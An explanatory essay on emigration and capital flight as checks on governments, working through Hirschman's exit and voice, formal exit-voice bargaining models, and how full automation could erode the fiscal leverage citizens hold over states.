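# Emigration and capital flight as checks on governments when economies no longer need people

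## How leaving a country can put pressure on its government

Exit means leaving a country, or moving one's assets out of it, in response to bad government. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examined how people react when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. A family that emigrates to escape a regime is using exit, and so is an investor who moves savings to a foreign bank ahead of a new tax. Social scientists are interested in exit because it might discipline a government without an election or an uprising. A state that treats people badly loses their work and taxes when they leave, so it might treat the rest better to keep them. How well this works depends on how much the departures hurt the state.

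### Customers and citizens

Hirschman started with a firm whose product gets worse. Some customers switch to a competitor, which Hirschman called exit. They do not need to complain, organise or even know of one another. The managers see revenue fall and, if they want to stay in business, look for the fault. Other customers stay and complain, which Hirschman called voice. In politics, voice covers any attempt to change a government's conduct from within, such as voting, complaint or protest. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that delays exit. A loyal customer puts up with a bad product for longer than its price and quality warrant, and meanwhile has a reason to speak up.

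Managers learn much more from complaints (voice) than from customers leaving (exit). Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up article that shares the book's title and first appeared in 1974, contrasted the rich detail of a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". A manager who counts lost customers knows little more than that something is wrong. If several firms are equally bad and unhappy customers circulate among them, managers may not learn even that, because each firm gains new buyers as fast as it loses old ones, and no manager sees a reason to change anything.

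The book covered states only briefly. Hirschman thought that economists had neglected voice because they admired competition, and that political scientists had neglected exit. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) set out to fill the second gap. States differ greatly from firms in this respect, because changing countries is much harder than changing brands. Emigrants leave behind relatives, their language and a working knowledge of how things get done. Hirschman thought this knowledge helps keep people in small countries, because citizens enjoy understanding the oddities of their own society and lose that pleasure when they leave.

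The hope that emigration would improve governments is two centuries older than this vocabulary. In March 1778, during the American War of Independence, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a reforming French finance minister whom Louis XVI had dismissed two years earlier, wrote to Richard Price, a British pamphleteer who sympathised with the Americans. In *Letter of M. Turgot, Minister of State in France, to Dr. Price*, he predicted that an America open to the oppressed of all nations would change Europe as well. He argued that governments would have to be just and enlightened because people could easily escape the effects of bad laws. He expected these benefits only if America avoided becoming a copy of Europe, a set of rival powers quarrelling over territory and trade.

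Turgot also expected the rest of the world to gradually see through the delusions on which its politics rested. This is a separate mechanism, since a good example abroad can rouse people who never emigrate. Price relied heavily on it in *Observations on the Importance of the American Revolution*, to which he appended Turgot's letter, and credited the war with "exciting a spirit of resistance to tyranny". In Hirschman's terms, Price was hoping for more voice, while Turgot's first argument relied on exit alone.

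Hirschman observed that Turgot treated a state losing citizens like a firm losing customers. Montesquieu and Adam Smith made a similar argument about movable wealth, which its owners could send out of a ruler's reach. But Turgot never explained what a king would lose when a weaver sailed for Philadelphia, or why the king would mind, and the forecast in his letter depends on that explanation.

In 1956 the American economist Charles Tiebout published a modern version of this idea, "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures", about local governments within one country. In his model, residents choose among towns much as shoppers choose among goods, and each settles where the mix of taxes and public services suits her best, without having to win a vote. To keep the model simple, Tiebout left out jobs and assumed that everyone lived on dividends, so no one lost wages by moving. People call this kind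 of choice "voting with one's feet", and some economists have praised it as more efficient than the slow political process.

Hirschman objected that people do not have equal access to this vote. Moving takes money, and in the United States racial discrimination closed many places even to people who had the money. He blamed this inequality for the ghettos and the partial ruin of big American cities. The objection also applies to emigration, because if the prosperous can leave and the poor cannot, a government has reason to please the prosperous, and exit may do nothing for the people the government treats worst.

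### Emigration as noncooperation

Noncooperation means putting pressure on a ruler by withholding something the ruler needs. Gene Sharp, an American scholar who catalogued methods of nonviolent struggle for decades, based his work on the claim that rulers have no power of their own. *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (Sharp 2013), a short version of his 900-page study from 1973, lists six sources from which they draw it: people's acceptance of the ruler's authority, their numbers, their skills and knowledge, the habits and shared beliefs that lead them to obey, control of property and money, and the ability to punish. On this view, punishment achieves less than it seems to, because shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch does not get the ditch dug.

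An emigrant withdraws several of these things at once. The state loses the person's labour and skills, and can no longer easily tax, conscript or punish them. Sharp therefore classed protest emigration (*hijrat*) as a method of noncooperation. It is number 70 in his list of 198 methods, and he defined it as deliberate and permanent. Nearby entries include the flight of workers and the "collective disappearance" of whole villages.

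Sharp had earlier classified voluntary emigration as a form of protest, alongside marches, vigils and the renouncing of honours, in his 1967 essay *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, which the Satyagraha Foundation has republished. Emigration can reasonably be classed as either protest or noncooperation. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Browse Methods*, noncooperation can be coercive because it can prevent an opponent from ruling or carrying out a policy. A dozen exiles leaving is a protest that coerces nobody, but half a country's doctors leaving could be coercive. The difference fits Sharp's rule that withdrawing consent matters in proportion to how many people do it and how much the ruler depends on them.

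The name *hijrat* recalls Muhammad's move from Mecca to Medina in 622, and Muslims who left British India in a mass emigration in 1920 used it for their own departure. Many Indian Muslims regarded the Ottoman sultan as caliph, the head of their faith, and resented the peace terms that Britain and its allies were imposing on him after the First World War. That summer tens of thousands of them sold their possessions and set out for Afghanistan. The Afghan government had offered to take them in but could not settle so many, and in August it stopped admitting them. Most went home, many of them destitute. The Ottoman government signed the peace treaty, also in August. This result fits Sharp's rule, because India had more than 300 million people and the colonial government did not depend on the ones who left.

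Eight years later, the peasants of Bardoli, a district in Gujarat, got a better result by staying. When the colonial government raised their land tax, they refused to pay it, and the government withdrew the increase. The two episodes differ in too many ways to show whether staying works better than leaving. Still, the peasants of Bardoli withheld revenue that officials wanted, and they could offer to start paying again.

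A strike puts pressure on an employer partly because the strikers offer to return if their demands are met. Sharp described strikes as collective, deliberate and normally temporary. An employer who gives way gets the workforce back the next day. A government that reforms after a wave of emigration doesn't get people back this way, because those who left have sold their houses and found other jobs. It gains mainly by keeping those who have not yet gone. Most of the bargaining power in emigration therefore comes from the prospect of further departures, and past departures matter chiefly as evidence that more will follow.

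Emigrating is also easier than striking in that it doesn't depend on what other people do. A strike fails if too few people join, and every worker is tempted to let others take the risk. Hirschman described the same temptation for voice in general, because everyone benefits from a better policy, including those who did nothing to get it, and so many people try to free-ride. An emigrant gets the wages and laws of the new country even if no one follows her, so emigration can continue under a regime that has broken every union and opposition party.

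Hirschman warned against assuming that leaving always has this advantage over protest. In 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, he saw protest change from a chore into something people wanted to do for its own sake. At such moments, protesting is much less of a burden than the usual calculation implies, and the case for leaving quietly is weaker.

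Emigration also makes it harder for those who stay to put pressure on the government. An emigrant no longer votes, marches or pays union dues at home. Sharp thought that people resist rulers most effectively through bodies the state does not control, such as churches, trade unions and neighbourhoods, and steady emigration takes members from all of these. The government also learns little from her departure, since she may have left over wages, censorship or the weather.

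### Ireland in the 1950s

Of the cases in Hirschman's 1978 essay, Ireland comes closest to fulfilling Turgot's forecast. Its population had long been shrinking through emigration and low birth rates. After independence in 1922 the decline stopped for about 25 years, including the Depression and the Second World War. Then emigration surged again, mostly from rural districts to British cities, where the language was familiar and the surroundings were similar. Between 1956 and 1961 about 15 people per thousand left each year, the highest rate in a century and enough to remove roughly one resident in fourteen over five years.

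Irish people had long called emigration a safety valve, meaning that the departure of discontented people reduced opposition at home. By the late 1950s, Hirschman reports, this image had given way to that of a haemophiliac whose blood was running out. He drew on unpublished work by Nicholas Burnett, who found a growing fear that Ireland was a dying country. The parties drew up rival economic plans, and emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time. In 1958 a national plan to develop the economy and prevent emigration passed unopposed. The plan attracted foreign capital and spurred industry, and emigration dropped considerably in the 1960s.

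Hirschman called it an open question how much of that drop came from the plan and how much from Britain's economic troubles. Britain had fewer jobs for Irish workers in those years, so fewer people might have left whatever the government in Dublin did.

His caution concerns the plan's effect on emigration. It leaves largely intact the link from emigration to the plan, which matters more for the theory of exit. Politicians were alarmed by the number of people leaving and changed policy. But the case does not show exit working alone. Emigration became a political force because the people who stayed could use their voice, through newspapers, competing parties and elections, to demand particular changes. East Germany lost people on a comparable scale in the same decade but lacked free elections, and its government responded by building the Berlin Wall.

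Ireland was also small and next door to a large labour market. Hirschman considered small states especially vulnerable because a big neighbour can easily absorb an outflow that is a critical loss for the small state. He called Ireland and East Germany "special pathological cases", useful because they expose a weakness that is hidden in other states. The Irish case may not apply to a country of a hundred million people.

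### Governments that are glad to see people go

A political community may well be pleased to lose a member, whereas a firm is almost never pleased to lose a paying customer. Hirschman noticed this in anthropologists' work on stateless societies, whose members settle many disputes by moving away. Claude Lévi-Strauss had described how Nambikuara families in central Brazil would desert a chief who demanded too much or failed to find food in hard times, and join a band they thought better managed. Among the Kayapó, also of central Brazil, the losers of a formal duel had to leave the village.

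The effect on the band left behind should depend on why people leave. If they leave because another band has a better chief, Hirschman expected their old band to try to improve. If they leave because they lost a quarrel, the winners probably feel only satisfaction, which he expressed as "good riddance". He admitted that anthropologists had recorded little about how bands respond to losing members. His evidence for improvement was indirect. If bands that lost members never recovered, the many bands would eventually have merged into one, and they had not. He also noted that they might have stayed separate because bands above a certain size work badly and stop growing.

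The distinction applies to states better than the evidence does. Most emigrants are workers or taxpayers, and some are also critics of the government. When a critic leaves, the government loses her labour but faces less criticism. Turgot's forecast holds only where the loss outweighs that gain. The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder have since included the government's dependence on the citizen in a formal game.

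Until now, rulers have nearly always had something to lose when people left, because they needed large numbers of people to grow food, run factories, pay taxes and fight. This would change under full automation, a hypothetical condition in which machines can do all economically and militarily useful work more cheaply than people. No country has reached this condition, so any claim about how governments would behave under it is an inference from cases in which people were still useful.

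Emigration would likely put less pressure on a government that could replace people with machines. In Sharp's example, the ditch stays undug because the ruler has no one else to dig it. With machines, the work could continue even if the men who refused to do it left the country. Wages would no longer provide much tax, and an army of machines would not need conscripts. If the state supported its citizens by taxing the machines' owners, each departure might even save it money. The owners could still threaten to leave with their wealth, but that would protect other people only if both groups wanted the same things from the government.

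But in the 1950s, people in Ireland feared that emigration threatened the nation's existence as well as its supply of workers, and machines do not obviously make up for the loss of a nation. This leaves open what a government that no longer needed its people's work would still lose when they left, and whether it would care enough about that loss to govern them better.

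## The two conditions a threat to leave must meet

A government may mistreat even a citizen it badly needs if it knows that she cannot leave. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) describes a game between a government and a citizen in which both her value to the government and her ability to leave matter. The citizen can also stand for a group. The game sets out who moves when, what they can do, and how much each outcome is worth to them.

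Hirschman imagined an accidental decline. In the game, the government harms the citizen on purpose because it gains what she loses, so telling it about the harm achieves nothing by itself.

### The game, move by move

The game starts after the government has taken something from the citizen, such as part of her income or a civil right. This benefit is worth 1, and all other payoffs use the same unit. The citizen has three choices:

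- She can leave. She then receives her exit payoff, E, which measures how much better or worse off she is abroad than if she had stayed and accepted the loss. The government keeps the 1.
- She can stay and accept the loss. Clark and colleagues call this loyalty, although it requires no attachment to the government. She receives 0. The government has the 1 plus L, the value of keeping her, which may consist of taxes, investment or political support.
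- She can use voice, which costs her c in effort or danger. If the government then returns the benefit, she has 1 − c and the government has L. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving, for E − c, and staying, for −c.

We can solve the game by working back from the last move. If the government has ignored her complaint, she has already spent c, so she leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays. The government can foresee this. If she will stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her however valuable she is. If she will leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1.

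The citizen can foresee all this when she makes her first move. If E is 0 or less, a complaint would cost her c and change nothing, so she stays and keeps quiet. If E is above 0 but L is 1 or less, a complaint would also fail, so she leaves at once. If E is above 0 and L is above 1, a complaint would succeed, so she complains unless she values life abroad more than a successful complaint (E above 1 − c), in which case she leaves without complaining.

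The government therefore yields only if E is above 0, meaning the citizen has a credible exit threat, and L is above 1, meaning the government is dependent on her. A government with L at 1 or below is autonomous. These labels describe a relationship, so the same government can be dependent on engineers and autonomous towards pensioners.

Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave based on their chances of being heard. Clark and colleagues think he had this backwards, since in their game the government listens to the citizen only because she would otherwise leave.

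### When the government thinks ahead

Clark and colleagues asked why a dependent government would take a benefit that it is going to give back. To answer this, they added an earlier move to the game, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit at all. They also made voice reduce the government's payoff, and they assumed that E is below 1, since otherwise the citizen would emigrate even if the government left her alone.

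Suppose E = 0.3, c = 0.2 and L = 1.5. The government gets 1.5 if it doesn't take her benefit. If it took the benefit, she would complain, because a successful complaint is worth 0.8 to her and leaving is worth 0.3. The government would then give way and end up with 1.5 minus whatever it lost from her complaint. It does better by never taking the benefit, so she keeps the full 1 without complaining.

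If L = 0.4, the government gets 0.4 by leaving her alone and 1 by taking the benefit and losing her, so it takes the benefit. She knows it would ignore a complaint. Complaining and then emigrating would leave her with 0.1, so she emigrates immediately and gets 0.3.

Being valuable does not protect her if she has no way out. With L = 1.5 and E = −0.3, she would stay whatever the government did, so it takes the benefit, keeps her, and ends up with 2.5.

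If a threat to leave works in this game, it works before anyone has left. Cumming (2026), in *Owning What Can Quit*, studied a similar situation at academic journals. A publisher that owns a journal can replace its editor, and the editorial board can resign and take part of the journal's reputation to a new title. Cumming coded 57 mass resignations between 2015 and 2026. In the 19 that involved an editor's replacement, no owner backed down after the board had resigned. At the *European Law Journal*, by contrast, the owner withdrew an appointment in 2018 after a collective protest but before anyone had resigned over it. Journals are very different from states, and a list of mass resignations leaves out most of the disputes in which the threat was enough. But this pattern is what we would expect if owners who fear losing their boards give way early.

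### A government that would rather she left

Clark and colleagues assume that L is positive, so every government in their article gains something by keeping a citizen. They do not consider a negative L, but their game can be extended to include one without changing the order of moves. Suppose L = −0.5, perhaps because supporting the citizen costs the state more than she contributes. The government takes the benefit, as any autonomous government would. If she stays, it has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If she leaves, it has 1, so it would give up as much as 0.5 to have her leave.

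If E is still 0.3, she leaves without being paid. If E is −0.3, she would rather stay and accept the loss than emigrate, but a payment of 0.4 changes her mind. She ends up with 0.1 instead of 0, and the government with 0.6 instead of 0.5. Any payment between 0.3 and 0.5 leaves both better off. Such a bargain exists whenever the government's gain from her departure (−L) is greater than her loss from going (−E). Some Irish landlords of the 1840s paid for their tenants' passages to North America for much the same reason. The bargain looks good to the citizen, who began with 1 and ends with 0.1, only because the government has already taken the benefit.

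A citizen whom the government wants to leave has some leverage, because she can refuse to go until it pays her. But the government doesn't have to pay if it can easily make staying worse for her than leaving.

*The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) models a politician who drives opposing voters away to win elections. The effect is named after James Michael Curley, who served four terms as mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century. Poor Irish residents voted for him, and rich Protestants of English descent voted against him. When a British officer asked his permission to recruit in the city during the First World War, Curley told him to "take every damn one of them".

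In the model, a mayor taxes the group that opposes him and gives the money, less some waste, to the group that supports him. Some of his opponents move out, so his supporters make up a larger share of the remaining voters. The policy benefits him if the tax drives out enough opponents, people vote strongly along ethnic lines, and not too much is wasted. His supporters may end up poorer, because their wages can fall when the other group leaves.

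Easier departure makes harmful policies more attractive to a mayor like Curley, whereas Turgot and Tiebout expected it to make rulers behave better. In the terms of the game, a rich Protestant had a positive L as a taxpayer and a negative L as a voter, and Curley cared more about the votes. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that a mayor who also cared about the city's wealth would pursue such policies less. Boston did stagnate while Curley kept winning, which fits their model, though a city can stagnate for other reasons. His opponents could also leave by moving to a suburb, which is far easier than changing countries.

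### Sharing what is gained when people stay

In Clark and colleagues' model, the government takes either the whole benefit or none of it. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) had earlier allowed for compromise. In it, the government and its citizens divide something worth 1. If the citizens leave, they get *a* and the government gets *g*. Gehlbach assumed that *a* + *g* is less than 1, so both sides can do better if the citizens stay. The surplus from preventing exit is 1 − (*a* + *g*).

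Citizens who have not organised can only accept or reject the government's offer, so the government offers them exactly a, just enough to keep them, and takes the whole surplus. If they organise, at a cost w, they can bargain. Gehlbach assumed that the two sides then split the surplus equally, so the citizens receive a plus half the surplus, or (1 + a − g)/2. Organising is worthwhile if w is less than half the surplus.

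Suppose a = 0.3 and g = 0.1. The surplus is 0.6, so unorganised citizens get 0.3 and organised ones get 0.6. If g rises to 0.5 because the government loses less when people leave, the surplus shrinks to 0.2 and organised citizens get only 0.4. At g = 0.7 the surplus is zero, and citizens get 0.3 whether or not they organise. Above 0.7, the government would rather lose them than match what they could get abroad. Full automation would presumably raise g.

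Gehlbach's example of voice fading in this way is Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly put up with long delays in their wages. The delays were concentrated among employers who dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from workers quitting. Gehlbach suggests that the workers did not organise partly because they expected to win little by bargaining. Hardship or weak unions could have had the same effect.

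The two models can be combined, although neither article does so. In the combined model, the citizen again has E = 0.3, and the government can take any part of the benefit. She and the government have 1 + L between them if she stays and 1 + E if she leaves, so the surplus from keeping her is L − E. The table gives her payoff before any cost of complaining or organising.

| Value of keeping her (L) | Government takes all or nothing | Government can take part, she cannot bargain | Government can take part, she bargains |
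|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Stays with 1 | Stays with 0.3 | Stays with 0.9 |
| 0.4 | Leaves with 0.3 | Stays with 0.3 | Stays with 0.35 |
| 0.3 | Leaves with 0.3 | 0.3 either way | 0.3 either way |
| −0.5 | Leaves with 0.3 | Leaves with 0.3 | Leaves with 0.3 |

The sharp cut-off at L = 1 comes from the assumption that the government takes everything or nothing. At L = 0.4, a government that can take part of the benefit takes 0.7 of it and keeps her. At L = 1.5, a government with that option leaves her worse off if she cannot bargain, because even a government that depends on her can take so much that she is barely willing to stay. Organising gains her 0.6 at L = 1.5 but only 0.05 at L = 0.4, so if it uses up 0.2, it is well worth doing in the first case and not in the second. Once L falls to E, she can get no more from her own government than she would by leaving.

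### People who cannot leave

Both models make leaving central to the bargain. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa objects that people often organise because they have no way out. He borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or easily find a cheaper supply, so a sudden increase might bring thousands of people into the streets, each encouraged by seeing the others. Schoppa also cites Michael Ross, Chad Hazlett and Paasha Mahdavi, who found that attempts to raise petrol prices led to protests in at least nineteen countries since 2006. Their count supports the claim that people protest when they cannot avoid a cost, but it does not show how often governments backed down.

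Schoppa expects governments to be responsive when leaving is very easy, because people can go, and when it is impossible, because people fight. He expects the worst results in between, where leaving is too hard for most people but easy enough that some of those who would have organised go. He bases this on reasoning about incentives. He has no data covering the full range of difficulty, and calls for experiments and observational studies to test his conclusion.

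Schoppa reads both models as implying that voice has no power without the ability to exit. That reading fits Clark and colleagues' model but is too strong for Gehlbach's, in which organised citizens get half the surplus even when leaving is worth nothing to them, although they still leave if bargaining breaks down. Gehlbach's model also contains part of Schoppa's argument. Suppose g = 0.1 and w, the cost of organising, is 0.25. If leaving is worth 0.5 to the citizens, half the surplus is 0.2, so they do not organise and the government gives them 0.5. If a harder border cuts the value of leaving to 0.3, half the surplus rises to 0.3, so they organise and the government must give them 0.6. Government policy has improved, as Schoppa would predict, but after the cost of organising the citizens have only 0.35, compared with 0.5 when leaving was easier. Gehlbach concludes that leaders always gain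 by making voice more costly, whereas restricting exit can leave them worse off.

Part of the dispute with Clark and colleagues is over the definition of exit. They count any way a citizen denies the government her loyalty, including voting against it. By that definition, people who cannot emigrate may still have a credible exit threat at the next election. Schoppa accepts that, under their assumptions, an organised group must ultimately threaten to rebel or to desert the government at the polls. If exit means leaving the country, both threats are forms of voice, which can work even when the border is closed.

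The remaining disagreement depends on one assumption in the game. Clark and colleagues treat the cost of a protest to the government as the same whether it gives way or not, so this cost cannot affect its choice. The game can be changed so that protesters keep doing damage, d, for as long as the government ignores them, though neither article does this. In this version, if the citizen cannot leave, the government gets L by giving way and 1 + L − d by holding out. It gives way when d is above 1, whatever the value of L. Even a government that would be glad to see the protesters gone would have to give way if it could not remove them or stop the damage.

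Schoppa's objection therefore still holds, provided that people can do enough damage. Under full automation, a strike would probably do very little damage, but voters could still remove ministers from office as long as elections were held.

Schoppa also argues that voice gives rulers information they want. A ruler who doubles the price of water and sees people begin to organise learns not to triple it. Ali Ahmed and David Stasavage, whose work he cites, found that rulers of early agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where they had trouble judging how much tax the peasants could bear. Those rulers wanted the information because they planned to collect taxes again the next year. A government that drew no revenue from its people's work would have less reason to seek it.

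### What silence can hide

Clark and colleagues warn that an absence of protest does not show that a government does not depend on its people. A citizen who cannot leave keeps quiet whether or not the government depends on its citizens, because it would ignore her either way. They give China and North Korea as examples of governments that may need their citizens a great deal and can still disregard them.

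Powerful people may be silent too, because the government already does what they want. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Departures are also hard to interpret, since a citizen may leave because the government would have ignored her or because life abroad was so attractive that she never bothered to ask.

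East Germany looked stable for most of the 1980s, and most observers thought its government depended little on its citizens. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Large protests followed in Leipzig and East Berlin, and in November the government opened the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the government had depended on its citizens all along. Gehlbach notes that protest had probably become safer in the same months, since the Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much of the change came from the open border. Still, the case shows that decades of quiet were poor evidence about whether the government needed its citizens. The Wall was better evidence, since a government has little reason to stop people from leaving if it would be happy to lose them.

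If a government that depends on its citizens is unsure whether a protester could leave, it may give in to a bluff. Clark and colleagues therefore advise people who cannot leave to keep that to themselves, though bluffing fails against a government that would not mind losing them.

### One departure and many

Most individuals matter too little to a state for their own departure to change anything. Schoppa makes this point about public services, where a health provider hardly notices one patient switching to a competitor. Some schools are even pleased to lose a pupil who needs expensive support. The citizen in Clark and colleagues' game can stand for a whole group, but only because they assume that its members have already solved the problem of acting together.

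The calculation changes when a policy has to apply to everyone. Suppose a government can take 1 from every citizen or from none of them, each citizen is worth L to it, and only a share s of them would leave. If it takes 1 from everyone, it loses L for each person who leaves, an average loss of s × L per citizen. It holds back only if s × L is above 1. If one citizen in ten would leave, L must be above 10, whereas a citizen the government deals with individually is safe once L is above 1. At L = 1.5, more than two thirds of the population must be ready to leave. This calculation also goes beyond the published game, and it leaves out losses that grow faster than the number of emigrants, such as the collapse of a hospital when half its doctors resign.

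A threat to leave protects people who have to stay only if those who can leave are numerous or valuable enough that losing them would hurt the government, and the government cannot treat the two groups differently. If it could, it would do better to spare the valuable people who can leave and take from everyone else.

A joint threat to leave is larger than an individual one, but it is hard to organise. Cumming explains why, using the example of editorial boards. A new journal succeeds only if enough board members move to it, so each member's decision depends on what she expects the others to do. Most will leave if they expect a mass departure, but most will stay if they expect only a few resignations. An outside body can persuade enough members to move by promising in advance to support the new journal. Emigrants can leave without waiting for one another, but they face the same difficulty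 when they bargain as a group, because the government has to believe that most of them would go.

A larger number of departures puts more pressure on a government only when L is positive. If the government would save money on each person who left, a larger exodus would save it more, at least until the departures began to damage something else it valued.

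## What automation changes in the balance of taxes and costs

A resident's net fiscal contribution is the taxes she pays minus what the state spends because she is there. Her departure costs the state money if this contribution is positive and saves it money if negative. In Clark and colleagues' game, the contribution is the most easily measured part of L, the value to the government of keeping her.

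### What a departure costs and saves today

When a 35-year-old nurse emigrates, the state loses the income tax and social contributions on her wages and the consumption taxes on her purchases. The country also loses her output, but most of its value went to her as pay, so the treasury loses only the part it taxed. Losing her skills may matter more than losing her taxes, for example if her ward has to close because nobody else can run it. But the state no longer pays for her medical care, or for her children's schooling if they go with her. It may also save on her pension, though this saving can be small because many states pay pensions to people who have moved abroad.

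The balance between what a person pays the state and what they receive from it depends heavily on age. The state pays for children's schooling and collects almost no tax from them. Working-age adults usually pay more than they receive, and the reverse is usually true of pensioners. A state does worst when people leave soon after finishing their education, because it has paid for their schooling and another state will collect their taxes.

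Full automation would put most adults in roughly the fiscal position of pensioners. This is mildly reassuring, since rich countries have millions of pensioners and rarely try to get rid of them. But pensioners are protected by their votes, by the decades they spent paying taxes, and by younger people's expectation of becoming pensioners themselves. A generation that had never worked would have only some of these protections.

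For now, states depend heavily on taxing work. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) covers the organisation's 38 members, which are mostly rich countries. In 2023, the latest year with final figures for all of them, personal income tax supplied 23.7 per cent of tax revenue on average and social contributions 25.5 per cent. Taxes on work supplied a little less than these two combined, because personal income tax also falls on individuals' dividends and capital gains. Taxes on consumption supplied 31.3 per cent, about two thirds of it from value added tax, and corporate income tax supplied 11.9 per cent.

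This dependence was still growing in 2024. Personal income tax revenue rose as a share of national income in 28 of 36 countries, according to provisional figures. The OECD (2025) explained that governments had raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures.

### The case that states would stop needing people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten the position of those in charge. A state funded by taxes on work gains from good schools, roads and courts because these raise earnings. If AI did the work, the state would draw its revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and a better-educated population would not increase it. Drago and Laine conclude that the state would lose its economic reason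 to educate people, support them or "keep you around".

They compare this with rentier states, which are funded mainly by a resource such as oil rather than by taxes on their people's work, and which vary widely in how they treat their people. To tell whether the change has begun, they suggest watching whether the mix of state revenue starts to resemble an oil exporter's. By their figures, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, and the OECD's figure for 2023 is similar, at 11.9 per cent. Both figures are too old to reflect much use of AI.

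One of their examples is about workers leaving companies rather than people leaving countries. Silicon Valley firms gave engineers free meals and did their laundry because an unhappy engineer could join a competitor. These perks depended on the firm needing the engineer. A firm that could replace her with software would have no reason to offer them, even if she could easily find another job.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone intends to neglect the public. They argue that people influence states openly, for example by voting, and indirectly, because states need workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Competition with other states pushes each government to give more of these roles to AI. Elections may continue, but as ordinary people contribute less tax, a government loses less by ignoring voters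 or cutting back civil liberties.

The state could tax AI and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give it economic leverage over citizens who no longer had any over the state. The payments would also weaken both of the conditions that make a threat to leave effective. If only residents receive them, a person who emigrates gives up the income, so she is less likely to be better off abroad, and the state saves the payment when she goes.

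Both works infer what governments would do from what governments would gain, though Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture and institutions can resist such incentives for a long time. Both works also treat two different outcomes together. A government with no reason to invest in someone may not care whether she stays, or it may prefer that she leave. Only the second government would save money from her departure, by an amount that depends on its taxes and spending.

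### What economists expect to happen to taxes

Modest automation would change the balance much less than these arguments suggest. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the 27 countries of the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. If governments expand public services as fast as people demand them, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of output. Almost all of this rise comes from income shifting towards capital, which most of these countries tax more lightly than work. If governments instead keep services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of output.

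Wages and tax receipts both rise in this scenario, although receipts rise more slowly than output. The treasury would still want to keep the average worker as a taxpayer. Bastani and colleagues hold the workforce fixed, so their model does not directly cover emigration.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, look further ahead, to machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work. They derive an upper limit on what taxes on labour can raise as a share of output:

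(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the most a government could in principle collect, whatever the tax rates, is 46 per cent of output when workers earn 60 per cent of all income, below 10 per cent when they earn 10 per cent, and about 1 per cent when they earn 1 per cent.

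In the first stage that Korinek and Lockwood describe, people no longer earn much but still do most of the consuming, so consumption taxes become the main source of revenue. Residents would still bring in some tax through their spending. In the second stage, autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly, and in a simple version of the model the best annual rate is about 4 per cent. This revenue would not fall when an ordinary resident emigrated.

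A token tax is one proposal for the first stage. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and AI companies often charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on this price. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that bills a customer one dollar would pay the government ten cents. The tax would apply only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage investment. The government of the customer's country would collect it, wherever the data centre was, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue.

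The tax would be difficult to collect, because only the AI company can see everything its model does, and it could under-report its tokens. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on typical use of that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps, and that a company running an openly available model on its own machines could avoid the checks altogether. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

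Irwin and colleagues hope the tax would counter both fiscal crises and citizens' loss of influence, but it is better suited to the first. A resident who spent 1,000 a year on AI services would bring in 100 at a tax rate of 10 per cent, and the state would lose that 100 if she left. If she lived on a state dividend, the 100 would have come from the state. A broader tax on businesses' use of AI could raise far more, but the state would still collect it after she left. Governments can therefore replace the revenue from taxing work without restoring the bargaining power that work gave citizens.

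It is uncertain how close any of this is. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that about 80 per cent of American workers hold jobs with tasks that language models could automate. The estimate includes jobs even if a person still has to do most of the work, and AI has become much more capable since. The paper also reports that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Neither the estimate nor the layoffs show that people in general are no longer worth employing.

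### A worked example

Suppose that before automation a resident pays 20,000 a year in taxes and costs the state 14,000. If she leaves, the state loses 6,000 a year. After full automation she has no wages and pays 3,000, mostly in consumption taxes. She now costs the state 26,000, because it pays her a dividend of 12,000 on top of what it spent before. If she leaves now, the state saves 23,000 a year. These invented figures illustrate how far the balance can move when taxes fall and support rises at the same time.

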